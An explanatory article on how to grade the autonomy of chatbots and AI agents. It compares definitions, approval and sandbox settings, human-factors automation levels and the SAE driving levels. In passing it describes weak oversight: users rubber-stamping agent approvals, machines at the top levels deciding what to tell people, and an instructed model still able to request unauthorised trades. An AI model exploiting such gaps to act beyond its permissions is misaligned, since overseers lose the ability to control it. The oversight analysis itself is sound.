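# Measuring the Autonomy of Chatbots and AI Agents

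## What autonomy means for a chatbot and for an agent

An AI system's autonomy is the degree to which it acts without a person's involvement in a given deployment, meaning a particular setting with its own users, tools and rules. Lawmakers, safety testers and software companies all describe systems as more or less autonomous, and many of them use numbered levels. Most of these levels are based on scales that engineers first made for machine operators and for cars.

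Most of the systems discussed today run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to generate more text. A chatbot is a system that mainly converses with people, in text or speech. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools, so that it can take several actions towards a goal. It might search a database, edit a file and then send an email about the result.

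Others define these terms differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed how researchers evaluate agents and found no standard definition of the term. They note that OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that runs a fixed script unattended would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Statutes add further definitions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024. They found that all seven include autonomy, but that there is no standard way to measure how much of it an agent has.

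### Automation, autonomy, agency, capability and permissions

Automation means a machine does a task a person would otherwise do. Autonomy concerns how much a person still takes part while the machine does it. A word processor that underlines misspelt words automates proofreading, but the writer makes every correction. Autocorrect on a phone automates the same task but changes the word without waiting for the writer's approval.

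This is a thin notion of autonomy, and some writers want it to include more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stay close to it. They mention philosophers' senses of the word, such as freedom from outside constraint, and settle on the capacity to act "without external direction or control". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) goes further and describes a highly autonomous agent as one that also makes its own decisions about what to do and how. A thermostat in an empty house meets the thin definition but probably not the richer one. The thin definition is easier to apply, though, because an outsider can often establish whether a person took part, while people can argue at length about whether a decision was the program's own.

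Anthropic also points out that autonomy depends on how a model is deployed and is not a fixed property of the model. The same model may draft letters that a clerk reads before posting them, or answer a company's mail at weekends with nobody in the office. Assessing a model's autonomy therefore requires knowing where it is running and who is there.

Agency is the hardest of the five words to define. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely enough to cover software. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs in the background of an application all day and does many sums unsupervised, so it has high autonomy, but they give it low agency because it can do nothing else. An agent with many tools that regularly stops to ask for its user's opinion has more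 agency and less autonomy.

Other authors would reject that use of the word. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) defines agency as autonomy plus intentionality, goal-directedness and adaptive behaviour. By that definition, an ordinary language-model agent that carries out assigned tasks has some autonomy but no agency, and giving it more tools would not change that. The disagreement is about what counts as an intention, and we can't resolve it by examining approval logs. For grading real systems, it is easier to describe the calculator agent as having few permissions.

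Permissions are the tools, data and accounts that a system may use. Capability is what a system can accomplish when it tries, whether or not it is allowed to. A strong model that must ask before every action has high capability and low autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil staff, compares such a model to an employee who could do a job alone but must seek approval first. The framework grades capability and allowed autonomy on separate five-step scales. Capability limits allowed autonomy, so a program on the lowest capability step may occupy only the lowest autonomy step.

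The ExxonMobil scheme would probably keep a plain calculating program at the lowest level however long it ran alone, because the levels of allowed autonomy rise with the scope of the work, from a single task to a whole organisation, as well as with the absence of people. Feng and colleagues leave scope out, so two careful frameworks can place the same program at opposite ends without either being wrong.

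What an agent can do also differs from what it is permitted to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) writes K for the set of actions that an agent can technically produce, given its model, tools and credentials, and A for the ceiling of authority that the person in charge has declared. Expanding K does not raise A. In the paper's example, a language model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to put together a trading order and request its execution, because the instructions steer its behaviour without blocking any action. A written rule and a technical restriction can both be called a "permission", but only the technical restriction still blocks an action when the model's output departs from the rule.

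Commercial products have separate settings for some of these things. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has one setting for what it can technically access (the sandbox) and another for when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists common combinations of these settings, including one for unattended runs in which Codex can only read files and never asks for approval. Like the calculator, Codex then has few permissions but high autonomy.

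The companies' settings separate permissions from autonomy more clearly than their wording does. OpenAI tells users that they can turn off approval requests and still control Codex's "level of autonomy" through the sandbox, which treats permissions as part of autonomy. Anthropic's *Permission modes* makes the same division for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but a "permission mode" there mainly determines whether the agent asks first. The sandbox and other isolation determine what an action can reach. Comparing two products by their vocabulary alone would therefore quickly lead to mistakes.

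### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own produces text and does nothing else. It becomes an agent when other software treats some of that text as requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex:

1. The software assembles a prompt from the user's message, some standing instructions and a description of every available tool.
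2. The model receives the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a piece of software. A tool call might be a command to list the files in a folder.
3. If the output is a tool call, the software runs it and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

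Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a failing test. The model's first output is a call to run the test. The software runs it and adds the error message to the prompt. The model's next three outputs are calls to open the file named in the error, edit a line, and run the test again. The test passes, and the model writes that it has fixed the problem. Everything from the programmer's message to the model's final message is one turn. Bolin mentions that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the whole conversation at every step, so the continuity between steps comes from the text that the software passes back to the model.

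Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, call the surrounding software the harness. They don't call a system an "AI agent" unless it has the loop, although it is disputed whether the loop marks a difference in kind. The important point for autonomy is between steps 2 and 3, when the model has produced a request but nothing has happened yet. The harness can run the request at once, refuse it, or hold it until a person agrees, and a developer can switch between these options without changing the model. Capability and autonomy can therefore vary separately in practice as well as in theory.

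Many chat products now run the same cycle inside a single reply. When a chatbot searches the web before it answers, the model produces a tool call, the software fetches pages, and the model writes its reply with those pages in the prompt, while the user sees only a short delay. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could still contrast ChatGPT-3.5, which only completed a chat, with a version of Claude that had tools. That contrast has since faded. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work*, a user can start a task from a phone and check on a longer job between meetings, and the desktop version can use the files and applications on the user's computer. The Codex app merged into the same desktop program. In September the company announced agents that take on ongoing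 responsibilities, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presents ChatGPT as a place where people and agents work together.

"Chatbot" and "agent" can refer to two uses of the same system, and one person sometimes switches between them within an hour. A rule or test for "chatbots" therefore has to specify which use it means.

### Assigned and exercised autonomy

Assigned autonomy is the independence that people mean to give a system through its design, settings and permissions. Exercised autonomy is the independence that people observe when the system is in use. Feng and colleagues define assigned autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user. Anthropic studied exercised autonomy in Claude Code and concluded that the model, the user and the product together produce it.

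The two can differ in either direction. An agent may be allowed to continue alone but still stop to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The opposite gap, where an agent exercises more autonomy than its setting assigns, is more worrying. Claude Code's Manual mode assigns it very little autonomy, since it must wait for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Yet users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, so they do push back on some things. When a user approves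 requests without reading them, the agent acts almost independently despite the restrictive setting.

In response, Anthropic started new sessions on several subscription plans in auto mode from 14 August 2026. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The model doing the work could stay the same. If autonomy means the absence of people, this change raises it, though it may also lower risk if the classifier catches more dangerous commands than a tired programmer would.

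Definitions of autonomy can also give different results when agents work for other agents. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI, so in their scheme a supervising agent that assigns a job and approves each step would lower its subordinate's autonomy. Under a definition that counts only human involvement, the subordinate's autonomy would stay the same.

### Four test systems

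Four invented systems will serve as test cases for the scales. All four could use the same language model, so the model stays constant while the tools, the settings and the people around it vary.

| Test system | What it may use | Where a person takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Advice chatbot | No tools | A user reads each reply and decides what to do about it |
| Service voice agent | Customer records and the power to issue refunds | A customer speaks with it; the company's staff may or may not be listening |
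| Coding agent | Files and commands on a programmer's computer | The programmer approves each action, unless they have told it not to ask |
| Overnight agent | The data and accounts that its owner has connected | Nobody is present while it runs on its schedule; someone may read the results in the morning |

The advice chatbot can still do harm, but only through what a reader believes or does. The service voice agent deals with a person throughout the exchange, but that person is a customer seeking a refund, not an overseer, meaning someone responsible for checking the system. The coding agent is really two deployments, and one setting determines which is in use. Agents like the overnight one already exist. Anthropic reports that its customer Nuro runs research agents through the night that try to improve test scores and hand over finished code for review by morning.

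### What an ordinal scale permits

Nearly everyone would place the overnight agent above the advice chatbot. It is harder to rank the service voice agent against the coding agent with its approvals switched off, because a person talks to the first throughout and a programmer may be watching the second on screen. A numbered scale requires an answer, and the kind of number it produces matters.

Autonomy levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since second place may be a tenth of a second behind first or a full minute. Systems at each level can also be counted, so a company can report that six of its ten agents are at level 3 or above.

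Autonomy levels that only rank systems cannot be meaningfully averaged. Suppose one company runs two agents, at levels 1 and 5, and a competitor runs two at levels 3 and 4. The averages are 3 and 3.5, so the competitor's agents look more autonomous. If the top level is renamed "9", every system keeps its place in the order, so the new labels are as good as the old ones. But the first company's average rises to 5 while the competitor's stays at 3.5, so the first company's agents now look more autonomous, even though no agent has changed.

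For a similar reason, level numbers can't show that one system is "twice as autonomous" as another, because the ratio depends on where the numbering starts. If two systems are at levels 4 and 2 on a scale that starts at 1, they would be at levels 3 and 1 if the same scale started at 0, which would make one three times as autonomous as the other.

Researchers average such scores anyway, sometimes with little harm. Anthropic had Claude score the autonomy of 998,481 individual tool calls from 1 to 10, grouped similar calls together and calculated the mean for each group. The company describes the scores as comparative indicators and set no rigid criteria for each number. That is reasonable for individual scores, but taking a mean assumes that the steps between numbers are equal. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 and moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory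 averaged 2.9, a gap wide enough that their order would probably stay the same under most sensible renumberings of the scale. The order of cryptocurrency trading, at 7.7, and sending meeting reminders, at 7.6, could easily reverse.

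## Levels of automation in human-factors research

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. Its best-known scale of automation comes from a report on underwater robots, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The report reviewed how an operator could remotely control an undersea vehicle, including its mechanical arms and sensors, as it searched for, recovered or handled objects. Nobody at the time could build a robot that did such work alone, according to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). Sheridan and Verplank therefore proposed levels of automation to get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine.

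### The ten levels

The table below paraphrases two versions of the scale. The 1978 column follows the wording that Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) reproduce in *Human control of AI systems*. The other column follows the shorter list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which later writers usually quote. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) traces almost the same list to a 1992 work by Sheridan.

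| Level | 1978 version | 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person can ignore | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | The computer suggests one option |
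| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The same |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and gives the person plenty of time to stop it | The person has a limited time to veto the action |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and reports what it did | The same |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The same |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the person | The computer decides whether to tell the person |
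| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

Suppose the job is to take a nut off a bolt on the seabed. At level 2 the computer might list several ways to grip the nut and leave the rest to the operator. At level 5 it chooses a grip and waits for the operator to agree. At level 6 it announces the grip and goes ahead unless the operator stops it, and at level 7 it goes ahead and tells the operator afterwards.

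The scale grades several things at once: who works out the options, who chooses between them, who starts the action and whether the person is told about it. Up to level 7, the steps mostly shift choosing and acting from the person to the computer. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work, and only what the person is told changes. The original level 10 also lets the computer decide whether to do the job at all.

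Some of the rewording changes the meaning. In 1978, level 1 included a computer that carried out the operator's decisions, but the later level 1 has no computer help. A warning that leaves the operator two seconds to react would satisfy the later level 6 but hardly the earlier one. At the original level 10, the computer could choose to report back, whereas at the later level 10 it ignores people.

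The short list also leaves out most of the original's detail. Johnson and colleagues describe a three-page table with separate columns for what the person and the computer do, and arrows showing how each step depends on another. The table's title limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied them to whole systems and teams anyway. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

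That limit to a single step matters for AI agents because they may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. If a programmer approves every call, the coding agent is at level 5 for each one. If the programmer instead approves a plan and lets the agent carry it out, the agent is at level 5 for the plan but around level 7 for each call within it. A buyer therefore learns very little from the label "level 5 agent" unless the seller specifies which decisions it covers.

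The advice chatbot is somewhere between levels 2 and 4, depending on whether it offers several options or recommends one. The overnight agent is at level 7 if it always leaves a report and level 8 if its owner has to ask for one. The service voice agent is harder to place because the scale's levels are defined in terms of a single person. The customer hears about a refund immediately, while the company's managers may hear about it only if they ask.

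In some fields, designers seem to need only part of the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) looked for all ten levels in software that helps people explore data through charts, and found five. At the highest of these, the system acts alone and then informs the user. One program worked at different levels in different modules, which a single number for the whole program would hide.

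### A separate level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with that problem in 2000 by dividing a machine's work into four stages and giving each stage its own level. Inagaki illustrates them, mostly with aircraft:

- Information acquisition means collecting data. Radar that puts everything on a screen automates some of this work, and a system that highlights or filters the data automates more. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft may hold back the fire bell until it has reached a height of, say, 400 feet.
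- Information analysis means working out what the data imply. A laptop does this when it estimates how long its battery will last.
- Decision selection means choosing what to do. When a collision is likely, an airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb, for instance, and they should start the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki places this advice at level 4, because pilots may disregard it when they are sure it is wrong.
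- Action implementation means carrying out the choice. A photocopier can sort and staple the pages, or leave one or both jobs to the user.

With four levels, a designer can see where a machine does a lot and where it does nothing. The collision-avoidance system, for example, detects the danger and chooses the response but can't move the aircraft. Inagaki thinks aviation may sometimes automate action too little. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 tried to climb after a ground-proximity warning but failed to retract the speed brake they had extended earlier, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that retracting the brake automatically could have prevented the crash. Even with this higher level of action automation, the pilots would still have decided whether to climb.

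Parasuraman and colleagues also meant the model to guide design. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* summarises the procedure. A designer picks a level of automation for one stage, considers its likely effects on the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and adjusts the level if those effects are too harmful. The designer then weighs how reliable the automation is and how much harm a bad outcome would do, and repeats the process for the other stages. The procedure works only if levels affect people in fairly predictable ways.

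### Normal operation and failure

Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested that assumption in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task in which conditions kept changing, and the automation failed several times during the trials. Endsley and Kaber used their own set of levels, which divided four functions between the person and the computer: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They measured performance, workload and situation awareness, which is roughly how well an operator knows what is going on.

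While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer implemented the actions. But when the automation failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been implementing the actions for them. Leaving the selection of options to the computer reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but performance rose only slightly.

More surprisingly, performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Perhaps comparing two sets of suggestions took too long when the task kept changing. The finding suggests that half-automating a stage doesn't necessarily give half the benefit.

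*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already explained why failures are so hard to handle. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, yet still expect those operators to take over when conditions become abnormal. By then the operators may be out of practice and may not know what the machine has been doing. Tsamados and colleagues give the example of the US Patriot missile system, which has a history of firing on friendly forces. After an investigation, the US Army admitted that its training standards were inadequate and that operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking.

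In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined data from 18 experiments, because one simulation with thirty people couldn't establish a general rule. They merged the stages and levels into a single "degree of automation", which rises when a machine takes on a later stage of the work or a higher level within a stage. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

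Endsley and Kaber's operators had better situation awareness when the computer made the selection. That result doesn't fit neatly with the lesson a designer could take from the preceding findings, that the machine should analyse the situation but leave the choice of action to a person who may one day have to manage without it.

Another difficulty, which Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They examined the four separately and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. For each experiment, they reported Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends only on the order of the results. It ranges from −1, when more automation always goes with a lower result,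 to 1, when it always goes with a higher one.

Tau for routine performance was −0.816 among the military personnel working outside their expertise, so more automation generally worsened their performance. It was 1 among commercial pilots. Among air traffic controllers, tau was zero on every measure, including performance after a failure. More automation had no effect on the nuclear operators' routine performance or workload but improved their situation awareness, whereas Onnasch and colleagues found that it reduced situation awareness.

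Five experiments with mixed results don't refute the trade-off, because small studies often miss real effects. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt the ranking method, which they copied from the meta-analysis to allow comparison. Still, their objection makes it risky to apply the average result to a control room. The average result may be a better guide to ordinary chatbot users, who are more like students with a few hours' training than like nuclear operators, although the laboratory tasks were very different from a conversation.

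### The interdependence objection

Others doubt that more data would help, because they think the levels direct designers' attention to the wrong thing. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, took this view in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The task force concluded that the armed forces were using too little autonomy. But after reviewing many Defense Department-funded studies of levels, it called the levels "counter-productive" and recommended that the department abandon them.

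The task force mainly objected that levels describe the computer and neglect how it works with its operator. A drone may hold its course by itself while a person approves every use of its sensors, so it can be at several levels at once. The division of work may also change between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing. According to the task force, developers who treated the levels as a roadmap had added particular functions to machines without making the whole operation better at coping with surprises.

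The Defense Science Board task force proposed that designers instead ask how autonomy affects each person from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, how the division of work changes during a mission, and which trade-offs the design makes. For example, a system tuned closely to the situations its designers expect may give more precise results in those situations but break down more easily in others.

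Johnson and colleagues had explained the objection in more detail a year earlier. They start from interdependence, meaning that the person and the machine rely on each other. In their version of level 6, the computer needs the person's preferences and constraints as well as approval. The person needs to know how the computer ranked the options, how confident it is and how the work is progressing. If a designer lets the computer go straight from finding options to selecting one, without waiting for a request, the level may rise. But the person loses a chance to steer the choice and no longer sees the alternatives, and the level number doesn't show either loss.

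They also deny that the levels form a proper order. A computer that only lists options may already control the outcome if it filters the list and the person has no other way to learn what is possible, even though listing options looks less autonomous than selecting one. Their level 6 machine is just above the middle of the scale, yet it is fully autonomous in the sense that it can do all the work by itself, and not autonomous at all in the sense that it acts only at a person's direction.

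This argument is stronger against some levels than others. The order from approval to veto to reporting afterwards seems sound, since each step reduces the person's power to prevent an action. The order among the lower levels depends on what else the person knows. From level 7 upwards, the order depends on whether telling people less counts as acting more independently.

Johnson and colleagues make the related point that whether a machine counts as fully autonomous depends on the size of the task. The robot cars in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, were designed to drive a set course without help, but they couldn't necessarily have gone to a shop and bought groceries. Some entrants could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic. Those cars would also count as fully autonomous if the task were only to follow an empty road, as would almost any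 machine given a small enough task.

Some practitioners came to similar conclusions through experience. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration about airlines that had defined rigid levels of automation for their pilots. Several dropped the levels because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that can't be ranked from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

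Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to using a single scale from human control to computer control, because it implies that a person must lose control whenever the computer does more. He puts human control and automation on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both.

### What defenders reply

David Kaber, who ran the 1999 experiment with Endsley, reopened the question in the lead paper of a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber accepts that individual experiments conflict and that the models are imprecise. Kaber would still keep the models because they are handy and designers have nothing better, but wants researchers to develop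 finer levels that predict behaviour more accurately. Kaber also cites the car industry's adoption of its own levels as evidence that engineers find such scales useful.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a convenient model that predicts poorly is a bad basis for safety-critical design, and that researchers can reject a theory before they have a replacement. They also doubt that finer levels would help, because after about 65 years of work on dividing tasks between people and machines, researchers still lack the data such models need.

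In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off between routine performance and failure. Wickens helped write both the four-stage model and the 2014 meta-analysis. He argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns about usefulness.

The four-stage model addresses part of the Defense Science Board's complaint, because it lets one system have different levels of automation at different stages. But the complaint applies again when Onnasch and colleagues combine the stages into one degree of automation, because it isn't obvious whether a system that does all the analysis but takes no action should rank above or below one that helps a little at every stage.

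Neither version fully answers Johnson and colleagues, because four levels still don't record how the person and the machine depend on each other. That omission is serious for a cockpit designer. It matters less to an investigator who wants to know whether a person could have stopped a particular action, because knowing whether the person had to approve the action, could veto it, or was only told afterward largely answers that question.

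### The four test systems

*Algorithms in the court*, a survey about the fairness of automated judging, grades each stage on a five-step scale: manual, low, intermediate, high and full. The table below applies the same five labels to the test systems. "Full" here means that the system completes the stage without needing anyone's approval. The grades in the table are judgements. The coding agent has a row for each approval setting.

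| Test system | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice chatbot | Manual: the user supplies the facts of the case | Full: it works out an answer | Low: it recommends and the user chooses | Manual: the user acts |
| Service voice agent | High: it searches records and questions the customer | Full: it assesses the claim | Full: it decides on the refund | Full: it issues the refund |
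| Coding agent, approvals on | High: it chooses what to read, with approval | Full: it diagnoses the fault | Intermediate: it proposes an edit that the programmer can refuse | High: it makes the edit once the programmer agrees |
| Coding agent, approvals off | Full: it reads what it chooses | Full: it diagnoses the fault | Full: it settles on an edit | Full: it makes the edit |
| Overnight agent | Full: it collects data from connected accounts | Full: it interprets the data | Full: it decides what to do | Full: it acts through those accounts |

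The model describes the advice chatbot well. The chatbot can automate analysis fully and action not at all, whereas a single number would have to average the two or ignore one. If the developer adds web search, only the level for information acquisition changes. The two rows for the coding agent are just as informative, because they differ in how the agent gathers information, makes decisions and acts, but not in how it analyses the fault.

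The table is less useful for the more independent systems. The overnight agent and the coding agent without approvals have identical grades, although a programmer may be watching the coding agent and nobody is watching the overnight one. The service voice agent's grades differ from theirs only because it needs the customer to answer questions. Sheridan and Verplank's upper levels distinguished between a person who always gets a report and one who has to ask for it, but grading every later stage "full" removes that distinction.

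The model also does not account for whether a person checks advice before following it. Suppose a user pastes a tenancy agreement into the advice chatbot and asks whether to sign it. The chatbot recommends signing, and the user signs without reading further. Another user gets the same reply but shows the agreement to a lawyer before deciding. Both cases get the same grades in the table, low for decision selection and manual for action, although the chatbot in effect made the first user's decision.

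Pilots who obey a collision warning are in a similar position to the first user, since they move the controls but the machine has chosen the manoeuvre. However, pilots have training and instruments that may help them recognise a bad warning, whereas the user may have only the chatbot's reply. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens treated complacency as a possible drawback of a level, not as part of the level itself. The chatbot's grades therefore stay the same however complacent the user becomes. The grades describe the autonomy the chatbot is assigned. To find out how much autonomy it exercises, a researcher would have to observe how often users check, change or reject its advice.

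## Driving automation levels and whether they transfer

The most widely quoted levels of automation today are the ones for cars, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, first issued J3016 in 2014 and wrote the latest edition with ISO, the international standards organisation. Sheridan and Verplank's levels divide up a single decision, whereas J3016's levels divide up the continuing job of driving and also specify in advance who takes over when the machine can't go on.

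### The questions behind the six levels

J3016 defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, watching the road, reacting to a pedestrian and signalling a turn. The task doesn't include choosing the destination or deciding when to leave. A car that takes its owner to an address without help has therefore done the whole task, even though the owner chose the address.

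The level of a feature then depends on the answers to four questions:

- Who controls the vehicle's motion? A feature may handle the steering, the speed, or both at once.
- Who watches the road and responds to what happens there?
- Who provides the fallback? Someone or something has to act if a part fails or the car reaches conditions that the feature can't handle.
- Does the feature have a limited operational design domain? This is the set of conditions for which its engineers designed it. One of the document's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

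| Level | Name | Controls motion | Watches the road | Provides the fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does steering or speed) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
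| 4 | High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A person's role changes most between levels 2 and 3, because at level 3 the person can stop watching the road. At level 2, the car may steer and control its speed for an hour, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving, because the feature will miss some hazards and may not warn anyone. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but in 2021 it was still a level 2 feature, as Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). A camera checks the driver's face, and the feature turns off if the driver isn't paying enough attention.

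Automatic emergency braking doesn't raise a car's automation level, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. Ordinary cruise control is also level 0, since it holds a speed without responding to other traffic.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person or the vehicle must be ready to perform the fallback. The fallback may end in a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a crash less likely when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. In one of J3016's examples, a level 4 vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. At level 3, a person has to be ready to perform the fallback. Some level 3 features can pull over when there is a clear shoulder, but they remain at level 3 because they can't guarantee a safe stop everywhere in their domain.

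A person can also help without taking over. Wendling described a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in a control centre steers the car past with a joystick, that person is driving and the car is at level 3. If the person only sends instructions and the car does the driving, it is at level 4.

### What a level describes

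A level describes a single feature of a car and applies only while that feature is switched on. The same car might have level 1 cruise control, which maintains the distance to the car ahead, and a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams, but the owner would still have to drive it to the motorway.

The level also describes what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. According to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively establish a level, so manufacturers assign one based on their knowledge of the design. If the person in a level 3 car falls asleep, the feature stays at level 3 and the sleeper still counts as the "fallback-ready user". A level 4 prototype stays at level 4 while a test driver supervises it. The levels therefore grade assigned autonomy and leave out exercised autonomy. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), hopes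 the next edition of SAE's standard will make a similar distinction between a feature's "aspirational" and "functional" levels.

A level also does not measure skill. Airport shuttles that have run without drivers on enclosed tracks for decades count as level 4, but a level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. How much of the driving a feature does is separate from where it can do it, and the committee acknowledges that it combined the two into one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature therefore needs both the level and the operational design domain. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, treats the two together as a promise from the developer to the public.

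The committee calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are only names for categories, and it rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. Calling the levels nominal seems to go too far, because each step up to level 4 gives the system another part of the job, so the levels do rank features by how much the design leaves to a person. The committee wants to prevent readers from mistaking this for a ranking by quality or difficulty.

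The J3016 committee avoids the word "autonomous". Robotics researchers used it for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions, but other people gradually applied it to anything automated. The committee prefers "cooperative" for a car that relies on outside sources for important data, and it points out that even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands. A scale of autonomy based on J3016 therefore adds an idea that the committee deliberately left out.

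The 2021 edition is still current. The British standards catalogue lists its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. According to DIN, the German standards body, work on the revision, which has the same title, began in August 2023. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) keeps the rule that the level depends on which feature is engaged.

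### Criticisms and replies

Level 3 lets people stop watching the road but requires them to be ready to drive when the car alerts them. J3016 calls this being "receptive" and compares it to noticing a fire alarm without having listened for one. The car has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert, but a person who notices it immediately may still need time to work out what is happening on the road. Bainbridge's irony of automation applies here too, because the person has to take over in difficult conditions after doing nothing for a while.

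Wendling replies that a level 3 car must handle every emergency itself and only then ask the person to drive on or get the car off the road. Germany has already put this requirement into law. The requirement answers much of the objection if the car recognises every emergency in time, but it also makes level 3 much harder to build than its place in the middle of the scale suggests. A car's level can't show whether handovers work, because it stays the same even if the driver is asleep.

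The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is unclear as well, because J3016 allows a minimal risk condition to be a stop in the current lane. Smith argues that any feature that reliably stops the car, even in the middle of a motorway, could then qualify for level 4, and level 3 would disappear. Smith would therefore define an "attainable" condition, the safest state the driving system can reach now, and an "expected" condition. The expected condition is the state the system should reach given the road and the rest of the car, regardless of the driving system's own limits.

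If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both definitions. If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. The driving system has still failed, because the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. A level 4 developer promises that the system will reliably reach the expected condition, whereas at level 3 a person must do this. Smith would keep level 3 despite the controversy, because some carmakers are pursuing such designs and people need a term for them.

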